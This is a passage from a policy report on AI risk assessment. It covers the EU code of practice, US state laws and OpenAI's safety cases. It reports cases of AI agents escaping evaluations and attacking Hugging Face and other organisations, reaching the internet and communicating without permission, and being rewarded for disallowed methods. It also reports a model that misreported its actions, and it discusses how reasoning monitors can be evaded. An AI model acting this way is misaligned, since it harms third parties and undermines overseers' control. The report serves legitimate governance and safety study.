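Other developers have been slow to adopt OpenAI's method. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models included no tests of deliberate tampering. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release, though their survey mainly covers models from 2025.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The company said it did so because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and had vetted security partners evaluate it. Z.ai then released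 the weights under the MIT licence, a standard licence that bans no uses.

The delay gave outsiders a chance to examine the model while Z.ai could still hold it back. Z.ai released the weights of the previous version, GLM-5.2, in June, and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment in July. CAISI found that the safeguards allowed help with developing software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. By then Z.ai could fix those faults only in later versions. But strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards for two weeks protects only against users who don't remove them.

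GLM-5.3 is also a warning about worst-case tests. In its *GLM-5.3* model card, Z.ai writes that it built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from further training. Hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", and scores on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubled. OpenAI's fine-tuning had barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, so the gain from further training can differ greatly between models. An attacker with Z.ai's resources might have got a similar gain from the public GLM-5.2 weights. OpenAI's study left out a comparable scenario, for which METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and then publishes the retrained model.

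On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Defenders can use open models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such systems can fend off millions of attacks. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A developer could examine this disagreement before release by measuring how quickly its model produces an attack and how long affected users typically take to install the fix.

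## The European code of practice and American state laws: what the law asks for

Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI chose the tests, set the thresholds and decided how much to publish. The EU's AI Act now governs part of that process. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can do so. California and New York have also passed laws, which rely mostly on disclosure.

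### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

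The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need over 300 years for that, and 10,000 such chips would need about 12 days. The Commission can also add a model by its own decision, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria on artificialintelligenceact.eu include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the kinds of input and output.

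The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act sets the line at 10^25 operations to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were building in 2024. Models trained with at least 10^23 operations usually count as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Developers of models between the two lines have duties on transparency and copyright, but not on systemic risk. The computing power used in training is a poor measure of how a product could hurt someone. For example, a photo editor that makes fake nude images of strangers could run on a model far below the higher line.

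Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The 40-page safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns these few lines into a procedure.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission has confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance, though not conclusive proof of it. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting the same duties. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the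 list.

### From a list of risks to scenarios

A signatory first writes a framework, a standing document that describes how it will assess risks, which risks it will accept and who is responsible. It must then complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market.

The assessment starts by identifying risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents with such materials;
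- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- helping people to carry out large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks. It compiles a list from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It takes into account past incidents, information about similar models and anything the Commission's AI Office has communicated. It then considers the nature and sources of each risk, such as the model's tools or its tendency to deceive, and decides which risks are systemic. Mylius had found no systematic search for hazards in developers' published safety frameworks. The code does require "a structured process", but it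 doesn't prescribe a method such as STPA, and the company still judges which risks to add.

For each risk it has identified, the company writes scenarios in which harm could happen. It later develops them into a risk model, also called a threat model, which specifies the pathways to the harm. The chapter requires only that the number and detail of the scenarios be "appropriate". One such scenario would be Opus 4 advising an amateur over weeks or months, which Anthropic analysed. Another would be the quick path that Anthropic set aside, in which somebody gets a good plan and carries it out alone.

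### What counts as adequate evidence

The company gathers evidence from outside the model, such as expert interviews and incident records, and then tests the model. The tests must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which means that the results are accurate under the test conditions, that they are a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test, and that other people can reproduce them. The table sets some of the chapter's more specific phrases beside cases from earlier sections. Most of these cases predate the code, and none of the comparisons is a finding that a company broke the code.

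| What the evidence needs | Wording in the chapter | A case for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Enough participants or trials | "large enough sample sizes" | Anthropic's uplift trial for Opus 4 had 8 to 10 people in each group, too few to measure the difference reliably |
| Effort equal to an attacker's | "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" | OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker with millions of dollars might |
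| Realistic conditions | "match the expected use context" | The Raines' lawyers infer that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single requests |
| Enough time | "at least 20 business days", for most risks and methods | The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week |
| Safeguards that hold under attack | "under adversarial pressure" | X's block on bikinis missed leotards |
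| A search for surprises | "open-ended testing" | Experienced testers felt that the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for it |

Many requirements carry the condition "at least state-of-the-art", which the chapter defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. The standard therefore rises over time without amendments to the text, but disputes are harder to settle because a company and the AI Office may disagree about where the forefront lies.

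The company uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a probability, a square on a grid or a single word such as "moderate". This rule could suit both Leveson and Thomas, who distrust probabilities for software, and Wisakanto and colleagues, who prefer documented bands. A single word is much harder for an outsider to check, though, and two developers could use the same word for very different risks.

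### The safety margin and the decision to proceed

The chapter requires the company to describe and justify its acceptance criteria in its framework. These are normally capability tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one above the level the model has reached. The company can use another kind of criterion when tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four compulsory risks.

The company must also apply a safety margin that allows for changes in the source of the risk (such as capabilities that improve after the assessment), weaknesses in the tests, and safeguards that people get around. To take an invented example, suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can answer 50% of a set of expert questions. Its earlier models gained about 8 points after launch as users learned to prompt them better, and its tests missed another 5 points of ability. The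 company should then add the safeguards at 37%. Samwald and colleagues suggest considering the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company with a record of its past errors should use it. Anthropic did something similar when it treated Opus 4's score of 2.53 as too close to its threshold of 2.8.

A signatory "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This rule is firmer than any published rule in earlier cases where a company reviewed its own launch. But the company still chooses the criteria, grades the model against them and makes the decision. The AI Office can challenge the result, but it doesn't approve launches.

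Usage rules play a small part in the chapter. It lists "adjusting licenses or usage restrictions" as one way to limit a model's release, and it counts breaches of use restrictions as information to collect afterwards. Its examples of safety measures are filtered training data, refusals, filters on requests and answers, and gradual access. Any measure must withstand people who try to defeat it, which a clause in the terms of service can't do alone.

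Internal review must also meet conditions on responsibilities and resources. A company can meet the rule on responsibilities by having a board committee oversee the risks and assigning an executive who does not also run research or products to monitor them. Resources must be "appropriate". If the report of Grok's staffing is right, a team of two or three people would be hard to defend for a product that large.

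### The Safety and Security Model Report

The written conclusion of the assessment is the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. It must contain:

- a description of the model, its versions, how people are expected to use it, which instructions it should refuse, and the system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation;
- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold;
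- an account of how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- the process for identifying risks, the risk models and estimates, and the assumptions behind them;
- all relevant test results, how staff ran and scored the tests, comparisons with human scores where they exist, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test;
- the safeguards, their limitations and the protection against theft;
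- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and anything about it that materially changes the wider risks.

The random samples let the AI Office judge whether a test measured what the company claims. A score alone would not show that a model failed a question because it refused to answer, as the released gpt-oss did on some biology questions. The conditions in which the justification fails are just as useful. For example, a developer that judged an open-weight model safe because further training hardly improved its hacking would have to revisit that judgement after a case like GLM-5.3, where further training more than doubled scores on exploiting flaws.

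| What is due | When |
|---|---|
| Confirmed framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before it goes on the market |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Full assessment and updated report for a deliberate change to the model that undermines the justification | Before the changed model goes on the market |
| Regular update for the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
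| Copy of a confirmed update | Within five business days |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must send its justification for the launch without delay, but the supporting test results can arrive about three weeks after the model's public release. Smaller companies may give less detail.

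The public sees less than the AI Office. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. For most readers, the system card will remain the main source of information.

### Outside evaluators and models judged similar

Besides running its own tests, the company must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need technical skill and knowledge of the subject, and the company may not control them or be a source of income they depend on. A company may go without outside tests for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It may also proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then count the missing check as extra uncertainty.

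To qualify as a reference, a model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment, and the company must know it well and have no good reason to think it unsafe. The new model must then satisfy three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different scenario for harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
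3. No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

The exemption removes the duty to use outside evaluators, though the company must still do its own assessment. If the exemption covers every systemic risk, it also removes the six-monthly update. This saves scarce evaluators for models that are really new, which seems sensible, but a model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even though nobody assessed it under these rules. Small increases can also add up, as they can among open-weight models, because each release can become the reference for the next once it has passed its own assessment.

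Quick benchmarks are also poor at detecting a change in a model's manner. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, did well on the company's usual tests. The third condition covers differences in a model's tendencies, but only those the company already knows about, and in April 2025 OpenAI had not measured the change in flattery.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December on the understanding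 that amendments would bring it close to California's law.

| | EU (AI Act and code) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers assess | The four compulsory risks and any others they judge systemic | Catastrophic risks: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Catastrophic risks, on California's pattern |
| What they write down | A framework and a Model Report for each model | A framework covering thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors | A framework of safety protocols |
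| What they publish | Summaries, where necessary to deal with the risk | The framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Information about their safety protocols |
| What they report to the authorities | The full framework and Model Report, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
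| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the framework itself, while in the EU the AI Office receives test results and samples that nobody else may see. SB 53 doesn't state how much risk is too much, but it requires the developer to follow its published framework, so a company can now be fined for breaking a promise that used to be voluntary. The company can still change the framework, as Anthropic did days before it launched Opus 4, but under SB 53 it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

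### How OpenAI translates the duties

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI gives the European AI Office. The document doesn't mention New York's law. In the accompanying post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

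The document covers the code's four compulsory risks and sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for weapons when it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A fixed year is a good choice because a rival's release can't shift the comparison. OpenAI also treats a single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it acted as if the model had, much as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

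Several matters remain for OpenAI to judge:

- The company fixes in advance the test scores that suggest a model has reached a new tier, but it doesn't publish them, and the final decision rests on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".
- It "may" seek advice from outside experts and evaluators. The code makes outside tests compulsory unless an exception applies.
- For harmful manipulation, it has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after launch will often work better than tests before it.
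- Its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

The missing tiers for manipulation seem inconsistent with the chapter, which requires measurable tiers and an estimate of probability and severity for each compulsory risk. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version, since the public document is a summary. It also has a reasonable argument that influence campaigns show up in patterns across many accounts, which a test of one model can't reproduce. But monitoring accounts after launch can't provide a reason to stop the launch.

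A smaller difference in wording could matter more for ordinary users. Under the code, a company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, "propensities" (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI's wording requires only that capabilities have not materially changed. An update that made ChatGPT more flattering but no more capable would count as a change under the code, but might not under OpenAI's wording.

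### Powers, fines and the first investigations

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data-protection authority (IDPC).

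The Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The fine of 3% of turnover exceeds the €15 million fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would have little effect on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

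The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He found supervision very cooperative before the requests. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

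The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Claude had broken into three organisations after a configuration error at Irregular, a company that tested models for Anthropic, gave it access to the real internet. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

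By early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, to begin that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, which arrived on 24 November, and it had imposed no penalty. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies and how the two developers have changed their risk assessments since.

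Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. This exclusion is easier to invoke for a model that nobody outside the company could use than for one already on sale. However, Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model with systemic risk. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

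### The duty covers the model, not each product

The code's safety chapter applies to companies that provide models with systemic risk, "and not AI systems" such as chatbots, companion apps and photo editors. Suppose a small company licenses an advanced model and builds a companion app for lonely teenagers, with its own hidden instructions and a memory of every conversation. The company that made the model must send the AI Office a Model Report, but the app's maker does not have to, although its choices may decide whether a teenager comes to harm.

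The European code of practice narrows this gap. The provider must consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee, the software that others will build the model into. Its tests must match the expected tools and settings, and it must reconsider its report when the model's use changes materially. A company that sells products built on its own model must also monitor the model inside them. These rules suit OpenAI, which makes both GPT models and ChatGPT. They suit the licensed companion app less well, because the provider may know little about the app and can't test every product its customers build.

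Other laws cover some products directly. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess a major new feature on its platform, and the ban on nudification tools applies to AI systems of any size. According to The Brussels Times, individuals can complain to the authorities about a banned system or go to court. Neither the Act nor the ban requires an analysis of the companion app.

### Harms to one person at a time

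The code allows a company to assess everyday harms. The examples it must draw on when listing risks include public mental health, child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is "specific to high-impact capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models. Websites used much weaker software to undress women in photographs for years before Grok did. Cheng and colleagues found flattery in all kinds of models, including ones that anyone can download. A company could reasonably conclude that neither risk is systemic and leave both off its list.

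It can also be argued that such a risk is systemic. The chapter treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if it grows with the number of users, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can spread a bad habit faster than a website could. A more capable model may also be better at keeping a troubled person talking. The company is the first to judge whether a risk is systemic, and it has less work to do if it reads the definition narrowly.

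Harmful manipulation is the compulsory risk closest to the ChatGPT cases, but it requires a "strategic distortion" aimed at large populations or powerful people. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 agreed with a vast number of users, but nobody was trying to steer them. California's definition fits the cases even less well because it counts deaths from a single incident, and sixty people who died separately after conversations with the same chatbot would be sixty incidents.

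The code's rules on reporting incidents cover more kinds of harm than its rules on assessment. A signatory must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, even if the model led to it only indirectly, and serious harm to somebody's mental health within 15 days. It could therefore have to report a suicide resulting from a hazard that it was never required to look for. The report must trace the chain of events, and the signatory must use what it learns in later assessments, so it may begin to analyse the hazard only after someone has died.

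## OpenAI's safety cases: analysis before training as well as before launch

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The European code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, but this harm occurred during testing. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes the main model involved as an internal research model that it never intended to release. An analysis required only before launch would have come after the harm, or not at all.

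OpenAI's rules also applied mainly to release. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for deploying a model at the High level, and also for developing one at the next level, Critical. The governance framework OpenAI published two months before the incident applied its risk assessment to models released outside the company, and to internal ones only "in some cases". By August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

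OpenAI had already had warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents communicating in ways they were not supposed to and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July a security team dealt with a related fault, but the leaders of that response did not know how much the earlier observations mattered, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a post published the same day that they "should have". This account of May and June is OpenAI's own, because the outside investigators it invited looked only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents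 hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Several groups each judged only part of the problem. An analysis of the evaluation could have settled in advance which observations would require stopping it and who needed to be told about them. The analysis would also have had to cover the earlier training. Axios reports that OpenAI found evidence that it may have accidentally strengthened the behaviour, because models sometimes earned rewards after using methods they were not meant to use.

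### Which configuration to analyse

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during this kind of evaluation. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and harness, the software that passes a model its instructions and connects it to tools. The word "can" suggests that a drop that large is not typical, and the post doesn't give the underlying rates.

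Even so, with a difference of that size, a test of one configuration can mislead about the other. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 1 of every 50 tasks when it runs bare, and in 1 of every 5,000 inside the consumer product. Over 10,000 tasks, it would make 200 attempts in the first configuration and 2 in the second. A team that tested only the consumer product might reasonably approve the model, and its colleagues would then run the riskier bare version in the laboratory. Conversely, a test of only the bare model would greatly overstate the danger to ChatGPT's customers.

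OpenAI had a sound reason for running the evaluation with fewer safeguards: to learn what the models could do. Anthropic tested versions of Claude Opus 4 without safety training for the same reason. But a laboratory that removes safeguards from the model has to make up for them with isolation and monitoring. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had improved those monitors with knowledge of what happened in July, so the estimate probably overstates how well they would handle something new.

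The analysis therefore needs to list every configuration in which the model will run: training, evaluation with the safeguards off, use by staff, the consumer product, and access for business customers who write their own instructions and harness. Each configuration needs its own evidence. OpenAI measured the hundredfold drop with ChatGPT's settings, so it may not carry over to a customer's software.

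Staff use can also reveal hazards that planned tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a few employees used a model designed for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and then restored limited access. This was a reasonable way to learn, provided that the model could not do serious damage in the meantime.

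### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is one way to combine this evidence. Its top claim is that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Sub-claims support the top claim, and evidence supports each sub-claim. The case also lists the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries followed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why a system poses no unacceptable risk, both when they develop it and when they release it.

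A system card can list forty test results and leave readers to infer what they show together. A safety case requires the developer to state that reasoning, so critics can challenge a particular step.

This example and its figures are invented. A company wants to give a programming agent to 50 selected businesses for 60 days. The top claim in its safety case is that this release poses no unacceptable risk to anyone, inside or outside those businesses.

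| Sub-claim | Evidence | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can't use the agent to attack other people's systems | Ten hired testers tried for two weeks and produced no working attack | Somebody steals a customer's account, or finds a new jailbreak |
| The agent exceeds the customer's permissions in fewer than 1 task in 10,000 | No such breach in 30,000 simulated tasks, run in the configuration that customers get | Customers connect tools that the test lacked, or the agent behaves better when it recognises a test |
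| Staff stop harmful actions before they do damage | In a drill, the monitor flagged 97 of 100 planted actions, and staff stopped all 97 within ten minutes | The agent's reasoning becomes harder to read, or alerts arrive faster than staff can handle them |

The sub-claim determines how many simulated tasks are needed. If the true breach rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no breach in 30,000 tasks would be about 5%, so seeing none is fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower. Seeing none in 1,000 tasks would be very weak evidence.

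Now suppose the agent writes an online shop's payment page with an ordinary security flaw, and thieves use it to steal customers' card details. No customer of the AI company asked for help with an attack, the agent stayed within its permissions, and the monitor detected only routine programming. All three sub-claims are true, but the top claim is false because nobody had listed flawed code as a hazard.

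More evidence for the three sub-claims can't fix this. Suppose each of the three listed hazards has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm during the release, and flawed code has a 5% chance. The total is about 5.3%, and eliminating all three listed hazards would only reduce it to 5%.

The argument needs a fourth sub-claim, that the list includes every hazard serious enough to matter. The evidence has to show whether the team used a systematic method such as STPA to find hazards, compared its list with past incidents, and asked people outside the team to add to it. This evidence can never be conclusive, so the company should treat the safety case as failed if someone reports a new hazard, and pause the release until it has analysed that hazard.

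Sub-claims can also depend on one another. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi lists four claims about OpenAI's models that the research group Apollo is to assess: training did not encourage the models to subvert their safeguards, strong tests do not bring out subversion, the models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the last claim is false, finding no attempts during internal use is much weaker evidence that there were none, since the company might have missed them.

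### What OpenAI proposed for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers write such arguments before training. The paper concerns reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI thinks that nobody should continue a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model without structured safety documentation, which would ideally amount to a safety case. It calls a safety case "an aspirational north star" and concedes that one is hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

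The proposal covers technical safeguards, the running of the project, and the investigation of incidents. Its more specific recommendations include:

- reviewing training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and penalising models that cheat on them;
- tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress;
- attacking the isolation of the research systems with partly trained versions of the model, to find gaps first;
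- keeping records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter;
- writing down dissents before a run, in the form of "pre-mortems" that imagine how it went wrong.

The first four come from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and the last from thezvi's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior leaders would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

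That last rule would not have helped on 27 June, when staff responded to the alert and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI described a stricter rule in August. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If applied to an alert like the one in June, this rule would have required staff to show why continuing was safe.

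Thezvi thinks developers who fully followed the guidelines would be "miles ahead" of current practice, but he doubts that the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He also worries about any approach that relies on listing risks, a concern the payment-page example illustrates. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not staff use or public release.

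### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI had already stopped work twice by then. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while it strengthened its research systems (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). On 20 September a model in training nevertheless got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). If a safety case in August had claimed that the improved isolation would hold, the September incident would have refuted it within weeks.

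Training resumed on 1 October without access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that models now practise on stored copies of web pages. Agents that OpenAI assigned to attack the new arrangement still found weaknesses, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI also built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own.

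By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This process covers more of a model's life than the September guidelines did, but the word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the group will review.

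The people who write and challenge these arguments matter as much as the procedure. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" over sensitive information, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute about conduct, but written dissents are useful only if staff believe they can write them without losing their jobs.

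### Releasing GPT-6 Astra, and holding back its successor

On 7 August, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. Eleven days later, many of those workloads were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first and monitored all use of Astra that involved tools, which added an estimated 20% to the computing it monitored.

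OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in its post *Path to Astra*. On 3 September it began a limited release to selected organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

That restriction helps against skilled attackers, since fewer of them can reach the dangerous ability. It does much less to stop a model from taking harmful actions nobody asked for, which was the problem in July. OpenAI relies largely on training and monitoring to deal with that hazard. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report relaying AFP, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in early September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's monitors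 also examine a model's tool use, so they don't depend on readable reasoning alone. A good safety case for Astra would have reported how many harmful actions the monitors caught from the tool records alone.

The second decision became public on 28 September, when OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model had regressed. It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Limiting the release to trusted customers would not have solved this, because they would have received the same agent.

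In April 2025 OpenAI had launched the flattering GPT-4o update because it had no measure of flattery to weigh against the update's good scores. This time it had measured the faults and stopped the release because of the results, which is how internal review should work. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

However, OpenAI's explanation only compares GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, which is as weak a criterion for deception as it would be for flattery. OpenAI may also have had a fixed limit, but outsiders can't tell how bad the results were unless it publishes one. The company hopes to train the same base model further for later versions, so the tests will need to show that the faults are gone and not just that the model has learned to pass.

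### The objection that the conclusion comes first

A company that starts by claiming its model is safe and then looks for support will usually find some. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think work on AI safety cases risks this because it has borrowed the method's name but left out much of its practice.

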